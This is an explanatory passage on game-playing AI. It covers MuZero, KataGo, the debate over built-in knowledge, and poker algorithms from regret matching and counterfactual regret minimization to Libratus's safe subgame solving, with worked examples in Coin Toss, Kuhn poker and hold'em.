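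AlphaZero's chess openings were closer to human play than AlphaGo Zero's Go openings had been. During training, it discovered the 12 openings that people play most often and played each of them frequently.

### MuZero: learning a model in place of the rules

AlphaZero still needed the rules to search, because it had to know which position each move would lead to. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with a neural network. Their program, MuZero, has three parts:

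- a representation function h, which turns the observed board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state;
- a dynamics function g, which takes a hidden state and a possible action and gives the next hidden state and any immediate reward;
- a prediction function f, which gives a policy and a value for a hidden state.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once and g three times, then uses f to evaluate the resulting hidden state. It never constructs the future board. During training, MuZero takes a sequence from a real game, runs the model forward five steps using the moves played, and compares its predictions at each step with the search's probabilities, the results and the rewards. The hidden state need not resemble a Go board, as long as it leads to good predictions.

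MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength at Go while using a smaller network for each evaluation. Its learned model also worked well in searches far longer than those used in training. MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, and with up to ten seconds it still matched AlphaZero, which had the exact rules.

The same algorithm learned 57 Atari video games from the screen image. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, its median score was 2,041%, a record at the time. It scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human tester scored 4,753 points. Search during play helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulations. Search during training mattered more. When the researchers replaced MuZero's search-based training on *Ms. Pac-Man* with Q-learning, a method that learns action values without search, the program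 learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

### KataGo: the cost comes down

MuZero used 1,000 TPUs for self-play in each board game, far more than most researchers could get. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street tried to reduce the computation needed. His open-source program, KataGo, also starts from random play. It trained on an average of about 27 V100s, a type of Nvidia GPU, for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, had taken about 74 GPU-years. Wu puts AlphaZero's main Go run at about 41 TPU-years, though TPU-years and GPU-years are not equivalent. In three 400-game matches against ELF, KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games.

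KataGo saved some computation by addressing a conflict in AlphaZero's training. The value output learns from game results, so it benefits from many quick games, but the policy output learns from searches, which must be long enough to improve on the network. KataGo therefore searched thoroughly on a quarter of its turns, with 600 simulations at first and 1,000 later, and learned only from those turns. On the other turns, it used 100 to 200 simulations to finish the game quickly.

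KataGo also learned faster because its network predicts the final score and which player will own each point on the board, as well as who will win. If a player lost because the network misjudged one corner, the ownership of the points shows where the mistake was, which the result alone does not. Without these extra predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

Wu also put some knowledge of Go back in, including inputs that identify ladders. Without the Go-specific inputs and two minor shortcuts, training took about 1.55 times as long. He measured six improvements this way, and together they account for roughly a ninefold speed-up. He thinks the true speed-up is larger because the test runs lasted only two days, and he attributes some of the remaining gap to engineering.

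*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a paper about attacks on KataGo, reports that KataGo overtook both ELF and the volunteer-run open program Leela Zero after 513 V100 GPU-days of training. Later and stronger KataGo networks took the equivalent of more than 15,000. Matching the earlier programs no longer required much computation, but people still used a lot of it to build stronger ones.

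### Was the knowledge really gone?

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus accepts that the programs play superbly but argues that their designers built in a great deal. The designers supplied the rules, the shape of the board and the tree search. They also gave AlphaGo Zero convolutional layers and Go's symmetries. DeepMind's earlier Atari program had less built-in structure, and Marcus suspects that it would have failed at Go.

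DeepMind's own papers list the rules, the grid-shaped input and the symmetries as domain knowledge, so there is little dispute about the facts. The disagreement is over what the results imply. Marcus concludes that the results show the power of building in the right structure, and that other kinds of problem will need other structure. The later programs test parts of this argument.

| Built into the program | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
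|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | yes | no | no | no |
| Hand-made Go inputs | yes | no | no | no |
| Board symmetries | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rules inside the search | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Legal moves in the current position | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Grid-shaped convolutional network | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tree search | yes | yes | yes | yes |

AlphaZero learned Go without being given the board's symmetries, and it beat AlphaGo Zero, which had used them, 60–40. But it also trained on 21 million games, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million, so the extra data may have made up for the missing knowledge.

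The later program MuZero answers more of the objection, because it learned how moves change the game well enough to match a program that had the rules. It still received the list of legal moves at each real turn and the results from the game. Marcus had also predicted that a system able to handle both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either kind of program had alone. MuZero handled both using AlphaZero's search but not its built-in rules, which counts against that prediction. However, it needed a separate network for each game, and some settings differed between Atari and the board games.

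Marcus's case about tree search stands. Every program in the table uses it, and in Go, AlphaGo Zero with search is rated more than 2,000 Elo points above its network alone. KataGo's Go-specific inputs also support him, since they still sped up learning noticeably. But KataGo weakens his point that such a program might need retraining from scratch for a board of a different size. Wu varied the board size and the rules during training, and a single network learned to play on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19.

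Programs can reach superhuman strength at Go without human game records and without using the exact rules in their search. But these programs do not show that the same structure would be enough for very different problems. Marcus expected it to work for two-player, zero-sum games with no chance and no hidden information, and perhaps not beyond them. He pointed to poker, where successful programs relied on different built-in machinery. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero's method, too, does not directly address games of imperfect information.

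## Why does poker need a different method?

The search in AlphaGo and its successors covers only the current position and what can follow from it, which isn't enough when information is hidden. Brown and Sandholm show why with Coin Toss, a game small enough to solve by hand.

### Coin Toss

In one two-player zero-sum game, a coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees the result. Player 1 can sell the coin, which brings in $0.50 if it landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. Otherwise player 2 guesses how it landed, and player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

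Suppose player 2 guesses heads with probability q. If the coin landed heads, letting player 2 guess earns player 1 an average of (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. If it landed tails, the average is 2q − 1. Player 1 takes the better option in each case and so earns, over both sides of the coin,

½ · max(0.50, 1 − 2q) + ½ · max(−0.50, 2q − 1).

When player 2 guesses heads with probability q below 1/4, player 1 does best by selling tails and keeping heads, and earns 1/4 − q per game. When q is above 1/4, player 1 does best by selling heads and keeping tails, and earns q − 1/4. Player 2 therefore breaks even only by guessing heads exactly a quarter of the time. Always guessing tails loses $0.25 per game, and always guessing heads loses $0.75. Player 2 cannot do better than break even, because player 1 can always sell and average zero.

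If the selling prices are swapped, so that heads costs player 1 $0.50 and tails brings in $0.50, the same calculation gives q = 3/4. The guessing stage is unchanged, but the right way to guess is reversed, so a program that analysed only that stage could not determine which value of q was correct. If it guessed heads half of the time, it would lose $0.25 per game under either set of prices.

The prices matter because they affect which coins player 1 prefers to keep. A poker player facing a large bet has a similar problem. How often they should call depends on which hands the opponent would bet, and that depends on how much the opponent could have earned by playing those hands differently.

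### Why one value per position is not enough

AlphaGo's search gives each position a single value, and in Go correct values would be enough for perfect play. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows how such values can fall short, using a variant of rock-paper-scissors where the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against that mix, every choice earns zero on average. Rock gains 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 from scissors and loses 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 to paper.

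Suppose player 1 chooses first but keeps the choice hidden, and a program searches one move ahead for player 1. It finds three positions, each with an equilibrium value of zero, so the search gives no reason to prefer the 40–40–20 mix to choosing rock every time. But an opponent who noticed that player 1 always chose rock would switch to paper and win a point per game. More simulations would not help, because they would average the same three zeros. The values are correct only while player 2 keeps to the equilibrium mix, and the search wrongly treats that mix as fixed.

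Schmid (2021) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, that when information is hidden, a value must take into account how likely each hidden possibility is and give a separate number for each one. Suppose player 1 in ordinary rock-paper-scissors chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%. Player 2's best reply is rock, so player 1's three possible choices are worth 0, 1 and −1. If the probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, the best reply is paper, and the values become −1, 0 and 1. The value of the position after player 1 has chosen rock falls from 0 to −1, although the position itself is the same.

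Schmid also shows that near a balanced mix, a tiny change in the probabilities can make these values jump. Some later poker programs trained neural networks to estimate the values. The method behind Libratus instead began with an approach that computes a strategy for the whole game at once, so it needs no estimates for positions partway through.

### Regret matching

Simple self-play can also fail when information is hidden. In Schmid's example, two players each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. Player 1 wins 1 point if both choose A, wins 4 if both choose B, and loses 2 if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses A two-thirds of the time. If the players instead take turns switching to the best reply to the other's latest choice, their choices cycle, and each chooses A half of the time. Averaging their choices doesn't help, because a player 1 who mixed A and B equally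 would lose half a point per game to an opponent who always chose A.

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, has each player respond to the average of the opponent's past choices. The players' own averages then approach equilibrium, but sometimes extremely slowly. Poker researchers built on regret matching, a rule that the game theorists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000.

*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains regret matching with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player chooses rock and loses a point to paper. Paper would have tied, which is 1 point better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 points better, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Regret matching makes the probability of each choice proportional to its regret, so the player next chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with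 probability 2/3.

Suppose the player then chooses scissors and loses to rock. The regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. Added to the earlier regrets, they total 1, 3 and 2, so the next mix is 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. A regret is negative if the action would have done worse than the one the player chose. An action with a negative total gets a probability of zero. If no total is positive, the player chooses at random with equal probabilities. The player mixes actions because always taking the one with the highest regret would be predictable.

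If both players use regret matching in a two-player zero-sum game, the average of each player's strategies approaches equilibrium. If player 1 has earned an average of w per game, player 2 has earned −w. If neither player's average regret is more than ε, no single fixed strategy would have earned player 1 more than w + ε against the strategies player 2 used. A fixed strategy earns the same on average against those strategies in turn as it would against their average every time, so no strategy earns more than w + ε against player 2's average strategy. In the same way, player 2 can't earn more than −w + ε against player 1's average strategy, so that strategy guarantees player 1 at least w − ε. If both use their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching, and this possible gain shrinks as the regrets shrink.

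The argument works only for zero-sum games, because it uses the same number w for one player's gain and the other's loss. It applies to the average strategies, not the latest ones, which may still be swinging between extremes.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

A complete poker strategy has to cover every decision a player might face. Regret matching could treat each complete strategy as a single choice, but there are far too many. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has only 288 decision points but more than 10^86 strategies that don't use randomness. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) solved this problem with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which tracks regret separately at every decision point.

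These decision points are called information sets. Each one is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart. Kuhn poker, one of the smallest poker games, has 12 information sets. Its deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Both players put one chip in the pot, receive one card each and may bet one more chip. If player 2 holds the queen and player 1 has bet, the information set contains two positions, because player 1 could have the jack or the king.

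To compare actions, CFR computes the counterfactual value of each action a at each information set I:

v(I, a) = sum over positions h in I of π₋ᵢ(h) · u(h, a).

Here u(h, a) is the player's expected result from position h after taking action a, if both players then follow their current strategies. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to h, assuming the player chooses every action needed to reach it. The word "counterfactual" refers to this assumption. The weight leaves out the player's own probability of reaching h, so the algorithm can keep improving decisions in positions that the player's current strategy avoids.

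In the Kuhn poker example, suppose player 1 currently bets every time with the king and half of the time with the jack. Each deal has a probability of 1/6, so the weights are 1/6 for the king and 1/12 for the jack. Player 2 loses 1 chip by folding. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. The counterfactual values are

- call: (1/12) × 2 + (1/6) × (−2) = −1/6;
- fold: (1/12) × (−1) + (1/6) × (−1) = −1/4.

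If player 2 currently calls half of the time, the value of the current strategy at this point, v(I), is −5/24. Calling is 1/24 better than that and folding is 1/24 worse. CFR adds these differences to the running totals:

R_T(I, a) = R_{T−1}(I, a) + v(I, a) − v(I).

Regret matching then turns the positive totals into the probabilities for the next iteration. If this was the first iteration, player 2 will now always call a bet with the queen. Player 1 then loses more by bluffing with the jack than by passing, so the regret for bluffing falls and player 1 bluffs less. If bluffs fall below a quarter of the bets player 2 faces with the queen, folding becomes better than calling, and player 2's regrets start to move the other way. CFR makes such adjustments at all 12 information sets in every iteration.

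Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so it is enough to reduce each of these regrets on its own. Reducing them separately doesn't bring back the problem from Coin Toss, because the weights link the decisions. In Coin Toss, the weights for player 2's guess depend on which coins player 1 currently keeps, and player 1's regrets for keeping them depend on the selling prices.

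The theorem also gives a rate. After T iterations, a player's average regret is at most

Δ · |I| · √A / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the best and worst possible results, |I| is the number of the player's information sets, and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. Because of the square root, halving this guaranteed error takes four times as many iterations, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

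CFR's result is the average of the strategies from all its iterations. At each information set, the average weights each iteration's strategy by the player's own probability of reaching that set in that iteration. Neller and Lanctot write that this is the part of CFR people most often misunderstand, and that they expect the final strategy to be the answer. Any single iteration, including the last, may give zero probability to an action that a good strategy needs, because the action's regret total is negative at that point.

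### How CFR compares with deep reinforcement learning

CFR is a form of self-play. As in AlphaGo Zero's training, both players start with random choices and improve without human examples. But each iteration of the basic version of CFR goes through the entire game tree instead of playing separate games, and calculates the expected result of every action across every possible deal.

REINFORCE, which AlphaGo used for its self-play network, learns only from who won. CFR calculates what each alternative action would have earned against the same opponent. This requires knowing the rules of the game and both players' strategies, which is possible in a simulation but not when playing against a stranger.

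Deep reinforcement learning stores its policy in a neural network, so what it learns in one position affects similar ones. CFR uses a table that stores a regret value and an average-strategy value for each action at every information set. What it learns about a pair of nines doesn't carry over to a pair of tens unless the researchers have merged those hands in advance. The table makes exact guarantees possible, but it grows with the size of the game.

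*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) reports that most popular reinforcement learning algorithms do not converge to good policies in games with hidden information, in theory or in practice. The paper replaces CFR's table with neural networks, an approach that became important for larger games.

### Faster versions

Going through the whole tree in every iteration is slow. Zinkevich and colleagues already avoided this for poker by dealing one random set of cards per iteration. They grouped similar hands in limit hold'em to get a smaller game with 1.65 × 10^12 states, and each iteration visited only 18,496 of them. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability in the smaller game was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. By comparison, a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. The researchers could not yet measure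 exploitability in the full game, so the 2.2 does not cover opponents who exploit the grouping itself.

Monte Carlo CFR extends the idea to other games. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, by Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, describes an algorithm that covers only a random part of the tree in each iteration and divides each result by the probability of having sampled it. If a line is worth 10 points and the algorithm samples it a quarter of the time, the line counts as 40 when sampled and 0 otherwise, which still averages 10. The regret updates are therefore the same on average as in ordinary CFR, but noisier.

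Lanctot and colleagues tested two versions of Monte Carlo CFR. External sampling tries every action of one player but samples the cards and the opponent's actions. Outcome sampling follows a single line of play to the end. In a bidding card game called Goofspiel, with about 98 million positions, one iteration took 110 seconds for ordinary CFR, 0.15 seconds for external sampling and 0.00015 seconds for outcome sampling. Sampling needs more iterations, but for external sampling, the number guaranteed to be enough is only a constant factor higher. In games where the players make about equally many decisions, each iteration of external sampling visits roughly the square root of the number of positions. Libratus used an improved version of Monte Carlo CFR.

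CFR+, described in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014), speeds up the learning in another way, by resetting negative regret totals to zero. Suppose an action has a total regret of −500 and then starts to do better than the current strategy by 1 point per iteration. Ordinary CFR gives it no probability for another 500 iterations, while CFR+ gives it some after the first. CFR+ also updates the players in turn and gives later iterations more weight in the average. In tests on a one-card poker game and part of no-limit hold'em, it reached the same accuracy more than ten times as fast as CFR. The regret table also contained many zeros, which made it easier to compress.

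The theory does not fully explain this speed. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015), Tammelin, Burch and colleagues proved a further bound on the regret of the new rule, but offered it only as a hint about why CFR+ works so well. Brown and Sandholm found that CFR+ converges much faster in practice than the theory guarantees, but performs relatively poorly in games where some actions are very bad mistakes. They designed variants that give less weight to early iterations, and one of these outperformed CFR+ in every game they tested.

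Researchers have since started to automate the design of such variants. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. Starting from CFR+, it produced an algorithm that had the lowest exploitability in 15 of 18 small games, compared with seven versions designed by people. A simpler version that kept three of its features did slightly better than the full algorithm on the 14 games that the search had not used. It left the first 500 of 1,000 iterations out of the average, quickly discounted negative regrets, and predicted how the regrets would change next. The first two features are close to ideas in Tammelin's CFR+, which could also delay averaging and kept regrets from falling below zero.

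### Solving limit hold'em

In January 2015, a team that included Tammelin announced that it had used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the program, Cepheus, at greater length. Even with equivalent hands merged, the game has about a thousand times as many decision points as any hidden-information game that researchers had solved before.

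Storing the regrets and the strategy would have taken 262 terabytes. The team compressed them to less than 11 terabytes and spread them over the disks of a cluster of 200 computers. Each iteration went through the entire game and took about an hour. After 1,579 iterations, or 68.5 days, exploitability had fallen to 0.986 milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/game), just under a thousandth of the larger forced bet per hand.

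Bowling and colleagues call a game "essentially solved" if a lifetime of play would not be enough to tell the strategy from a perfect one. They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and always makes the best possible reply to the strategy. This comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand varies with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck alone could hide an average edge of up to

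1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand,

or about 1 mbb/game, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Cepheus is just below this limit.

The team computed an average strategy but discarded it because it was more exploitable than the latest strategy. With CFR+, the latest strategy often approaches equilibrium too, although the researchers knew this from experience and not from a proof. They could rely on the latest strategy here because they measured its exploitability directly.

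The solution settled some questions about how to play. The dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/game. As dealer, Cepheus almost never opens by just calling, which agrees with the usual advice. But it almost never makes the last allowed raise in the first round, even with a pair of aces, though some strong human players do so with many hands.

Researchers also used Cepheus as a near-perfect opponent for testing older programs. Polaris, which had narrowly won a match against professionals in 2008, had an exploitability of 235 mbb/game. It lost only 22 mbb/game to Cepheus, which played a fixed strategy and did not look for Polaris's mistakes. The 2009 version of Hyperborean lost less to Cepheus than the 2008 version did, but its exploitability was higher, at 441 mbb/game compared with 267. Bowling and colleagues blame a technique that solved the game in separate fragments, which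 allowed more detail in each fragment but lost the guarantees that come from solving the whole game together.

### Why no-limit was still out of reach

No-limit hold'em is a much larger game than limit hold'em because of the betting. By Johanson's count, limit has just 6,378 betting sequences that lead to a decision, because each round allows at most four bets and earlier rounds don't affect the options in later ones. In no-limit, each bet changes how much money is left for later rounds.

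One pass through the roughly 10^161 decision points of the no-limit game would take more than 10^147 hours at the speed of the Cepheus computation. Sampling avoids full passes, but the program would still have to store regrets for all of them and visit them often enough to learn from them.

Researchers therefore used CFR on an abstraction, a smaller version of the game with fewer bet sizes and with similar hands grouped together. During play, the program rounded the opponent's bets to the nearest size in the abstraction. Brown and Sandholm write that this produced strong programs but not superhuman ones. Small differences between hands can decide a match at the highest level, and the abstraction removes many of them. A program could restore this detail during a hand by solving only the part of the game it had reached, but then it would have the same problem as player 2 in Coin Toss.

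## How did Libratus work?

Libratus played the first two betting rounds mostly from a strategy computed in advance, and worked out a more detailed strategy for the last two rounds during each hand. Brown and Sandholm divide the program into three modules. The first computed the *blueprint*, a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. The second, the subgame solver, refined the blueprint during play for the part of the game the players had reached. The third, the self-improver, ran overnight during the match and added missing bet sizes to the blueprint.

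### The blueprint

The abstraction that Libratus solved has about 10^12 decision points instead of 10^161. *Action abstraction* keeps only a few of the nearly 20,000 bet sizes that may be available to a player. Most are simple fractions or multiples of the pot, based on bets that the best earlier programs in the annual computer poker competition often made. An optimization algorithm picked some of the sizes for the first few actions. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Libratus* that the abstraction gives the opponent more bet sizes than it gives the program. The program can avoid betting a size that is missing from the abstraction, but it has to round when the opponent bets one.

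*Card abstraction* puts similar hands into buckets and plays every hand in a bucket the same way. A flush (five cards of one suit) with a king as its highest card might share a bucket with a queen-high flush. Libratus kept all hands separate in the first two rounds. The third round has 55 million combinations of private and shared cards, which Libratus sorted into 2.5 million buckets, an average of 22 hands each. The fourth has 2.4 billion combinations and only 1.25 million buckets, an average of about 1,900 hands each. Libratus could use such coarse groups because it never played the blueprint in those two rounds, and used it there only to estimate how much each hand was worth.

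Brown and Sandholm solved the abstraction with the external-sampling version of Monte Carlo CFR, which normally tries every action of one player. In about the last half of the iterations, the algorithm often skipped actions that had done very badly. If an action's total regret R was below a negative threshold C, the algorithm explored the action with probability

K / (K + C − R),

where K is a positive constant. Suppose K is 100 and C is −300. An action with a total regret of −600 then has a probability of 100/400, or a quarter, and at −3,200 the probability is one in 30. The algorithm also sets a minimum probability, so it never drops an action for good. An action that looks terrible now may become useful once the opponent's strategy changes. Brown, in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, points out that regret can rise only so quickly, which makes it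 reasonable to ignore a very bad action for a while.

Skipping made the algorithm about three times as fast, so Brown and Sandholm could solve a larger abstraction. To save memory, the abstraction left out some details of the earlier cards, so situations with different histories shared a bucket and a strategy. When the best play differed between them, their updates pushed the shared strategy in different directions. Skipping reduced this problem because situations that sensible play never reaches got few updates, so the strategy fit the remaining ones better.

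Brown and Sandholm write that their techniques use no expert knowledge of poker and no human data. This fairly describes the learning algorithm, which started from random play. It fits the abstraction less well, since most of the bet sizes came from earlier poker programs. In later slides, Brown lists the need for extensive domain knowledge as a drawback of abstraction and notes that researchers had written several papers on how to do it for poker alone.

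### Why solving part of the game can backfire

In poker, a subgame starts from the bets so far and the shared cards, which both players can see. It includes every pair of private cards that either player might hold. Libratus had to find a strategy for every hand it could have held, not just the one it had, because the opponent's best reply depends on all of them.

Earlier programs that solved subgames during play assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point. From this assumption they calculated a probability for each hand the opponent might hold, then used those probabilities to solve the rest of the game. This is called *unsafe* subgame solving because the opponent may have played differently.

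Brown and Sandholm show the danger with a deliberately poor blueprint for Coin Toss. Player 1 lets player 2 guess three-quarters of the time when the coin is heads and half of the time when it is tails. Player 2 guesses heads half of the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, losing $1 however the coin landed. If player 1 switched to the best response to player 2's strategy, player 1 would earn $0.50 per game.

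If player 1 follows the blueprint, the coin is heads 60% of the time when player 2 has to guess, since 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6. Unsafe solving therefore makes player 2 guess heads every time, which can lose $0.75 per game, more than the bad blueprint that it was supposed to improve.

### Safe subgame solving

*Safe* subgame solving drops the assumption about how the opponent has played. The program solves an augmented subgame, which has an extra choice at the start:

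1. The opponent receives a random hand.
2. The program receives a hand, with probabilities that follow from its own earlier strategy.
3. The opponent either takes a fixed amount, called the alternative payoff, and stops, or enters the subgame.
4. If the opponent enters, the two players finish the hand under the normal rules.

Each of the opponent's hands has its own alternative payoff, which in the original form of the method is the most the opponent could earn with that hand against the blueprint. The program can always hold the opponent to that amount by following the blueprint, so a solution to the augmented subgame cannot be worse than the blueprint against any hand.

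For each hand, the *margin* is the alternative payoff minus the most the opponent can earn by entering. A strategy is safe if no margin is negative. A technique called Maxmargin makes the smallest margin as large as possible.

In the Coin Toss example, letting player 2 guess earns player 1 $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails against the blueprint, so these are the alternative payoffs. If player 2 guesses heads with probability q, the margins are

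- heads: 0 − (1 − 2q) = 2q − 1;
- tails: 0.50 − (2q − 1) = 1.50 − 2q.

The smaller of the two margins is largest when they are equal, at q = 5/8. Player 1 can then earn at most $0.375 per game, down from $0.50 against the blueprint. This is better for player 2, who would still do better with perfect play and break even.

### Hands the opponent should not have

One reason for the shortfall is that Maxmargin protects player 2 against choices that player 1 would be foolish to make. With heads, player 1 could sell the coin for $0.50, while keeping it was worth $0 against the blueprint. Player 2 can let player 1 earn up to $0.50 with heads in the guessing stage, because keeping the coin still wouldn't beat selling it.

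Brown and Sandholm call this difference a gift and add it to the alternative payoff, which rises from $0 to $0.50 for heads. The smaller of the two margins is now largest at q = 1/2, and the most player 1 can earn falls to $0.25.

Their example from poker is a two and a seven of different suits, which players consider the worst starting hand. The right play is to fold it at once. Earlier solvers still guarded against an opponent who held those cards late in play, which made them defend less well against likelier hands. Libratus could let the opponent earn a little more with that hand, as long as playing it remained a mistake. Sandholm describes this in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* as giving back what the opponent has already lost through mistakes, which leaves the program no worse off than with the blueprint.

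One mistake can lead to many different subgames, depending on which cards come next. The amounts given back, averaged over those cards, must not exceed the cost of the mistake. In experiments on small poker games, Brown and Sandholm usually got better results when they broke this rule by multiplying the gifts by 1,755, the number of distinct sets of cards that could come next. The strict rule is wasteful because many subgames do not use their share, but loosening it weakens the guarantee. In one game, multiplying the gifts by about 1,000 worked best, and multiplying them by 100,000 was worse than ignoring them.

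### Estimates and the 2Δ theorem

Libratus also based the alternative payoffs on an estimate of what each hand would earn if both sides played well, rather than on what an ideal opponent could earn against the blueprint. An ideal opponent can earn a lot against a poor blueprint, and a solver that only has to keep the opponent from earning more than that may produce a weak strategy. In Coin Toss, the correct values are $0.50 for heads and −$0.50 for tails. With these values the solver finds the perfect strategy, because guessing heads a quarter of the time is the only way to hold player 1 to both.

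This works only if a simplified game can give good values even when its strategies are poor. Brown and Sandholm tested that on a two-round version of hold'em that was small enough to solve. An abstraction 0.02% of the game's size produced strategies that an opponent could beat by 112 mbb/game in one position and 21 in the other. But its estimate of the game's value for the second player was 35 mbb/game, close to the true value of about 37.

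The theorem in the Libratus paper covers errors in the estimates. Let σ\* be the least exploitable strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames, and suppose every estimate is within Δ of what the opponent's hand could earn against σ\*. If the solver maximizes the smallest margin, its strategy σ′ satisfies

e(σ′) ≤ e(σ\*) + 2Δ,

where e is exploitability. The argument takes three steps:

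1. An estimate may be too low by Δ. Measured against the estimates, σ\* therefore has no margin below −Δ.
2. The solver finds a strategy whose smallest margin is at least as good as that of σ\*. No hand can earn more than its estimate plus Δ.
3. An estimate may also be too high by Δ, so no hand can earn more than its true value plus 2Δ.

For example, suppose the Coin Toss estimates are $0.40 for heads and −$0.40 for tails, each off by $0.10. The solver then guesses heads 30% of the time and loses at most $0.05 per game, well within the $0.20 limit.

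"Safe" therefore means a weaker guarantee for Libratus than for the original method. Because Libratus uses estimates, the new strategy could in principle be more exploitable than the blueprint, and the theorem only limits by how much. The theorem also doesn't cover flaws in the blueprint's play in the first two rounds, because σ\* has the same flaws. Nobody can calculate Δ for full no-limit hold'em, since that would require knowing σ\*.

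Libratus also used unsafe solving once in a hand, when it first reached the third betting round, and safe solving after that. Brown and Sandholm explain that the unsafe method needs less information computed in advance and works well in some situations. Brown and Sandholm (2019) write in the supplement to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that repeated unsafe solving tends to do better on average in practice, although it has no theoretical backing and sometimes does very badly.

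### One hand, with an unexpected bet

When an opponent bet an amount outside the abstraction, Libratus rounded it in the first two rounds, as earlier programs did. From the third round on, it solved a new subgame that contained the exact bet. Repeating this as the hand goes on is called *nested* subgame solving. The team behind DeepStack, another poker program, independently developed a similar method at about the same time.

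This example hand, including the bet sizes in the abstraction, is invented. The blinds are $50 and $100. The opponent opens by raising to $280. The blueprint has strategies for raises to $250 and $300, so Libratus treats the raise as $300 and calls. The pot is $560. Three shared cards appear, and both players check (pass without betting).

The fourth shared card starts the third betting round. Libratus now solves the rest of the hand without grouping cards. Four cards are visible, so either player could hold any of 1,128 pairs. Following its solution, Libratus checks, and the opponent bets $800.

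Suppose the pot is $560, an opponent bets $800, and the nearest bets in Libratus's current subgame are $560 and $1,120. If we ignore later bets, a player who calls $560 risks that amount to win $1,120 and must win a third of the time to break even. Calling the actual bet risks $800 to win $1,360, which requires winning 37% of the time. A program that rounded the bet down to $560 would call with a hand that wins 35% of the time, calculating an average gain of $28 but losing an average of $44. A program that rounded up to $1,120 would call only with hands that win at least 40% of the time, so it would fold some hands it should call with.

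Libratus instead builds a new augmented subgame that starts just after the $800 bet. For each hand the opponent might hold, it sets the alternative payoff to the value of the opponent's best action on the existing list. For example, the best action might be the $560 bet with a pair of aces, worth $700 on average, and a check with a weak hand, worth $100. Libratus then looks for a mixture of folds, calls and raises that keeps the $800 bet from earning more than $700 with the aces, $100 with the weak hand, or the corresponding value with any other hand. To the extent that it succeeds, the opponent gains nothing by choosing an unusual bet size.

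Suppose Libratus calls, making the pot $2,160, and the last shared card is dealt. The current solution already covers this round, so Libratus can use it immediately. If the opponent bets, Libratus solves again. When it first solved a subgame in this hand, it raised or lowered its bet sizes by a random percentage of up to 8%. If that was a 5% increase, a bet equal to the pot would now be $2,268. The percentage changes from hand to hand, so opponents keep facing new bet sizes.

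Even without these shifts, the program's bets were unusual. In *Science AMA Series*, an online question session, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said that people typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot, and manage to use one or two sizes. Libratus bet anywhere from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot and could balance about ten sizes at once.

### The self-improver

The $280 raise in the example came too early for the subgame solver. So much of the game remained that Libratus could have solved it in time only by grouping many different hands together, whereas the blueprint already treated every hand separately at that stage. The remaining weakness was that the blueprint rounded bets, and the self-improver reduced this weakness during the match.

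After each day's play, Libratus took the first-round bet sizes that the four professionals combined had used most. It ranked them by how often they occurred and how far they were from the nearest size in the blueprint, and selected three to solve overnight. Brown and Sandholm chose three because their computers could usually solve that many accurately enough in 24 hours. If a solution had converged by morning, they added it to the blueprint, and Libratus used it whenever an opponent bet that amount or close to it.

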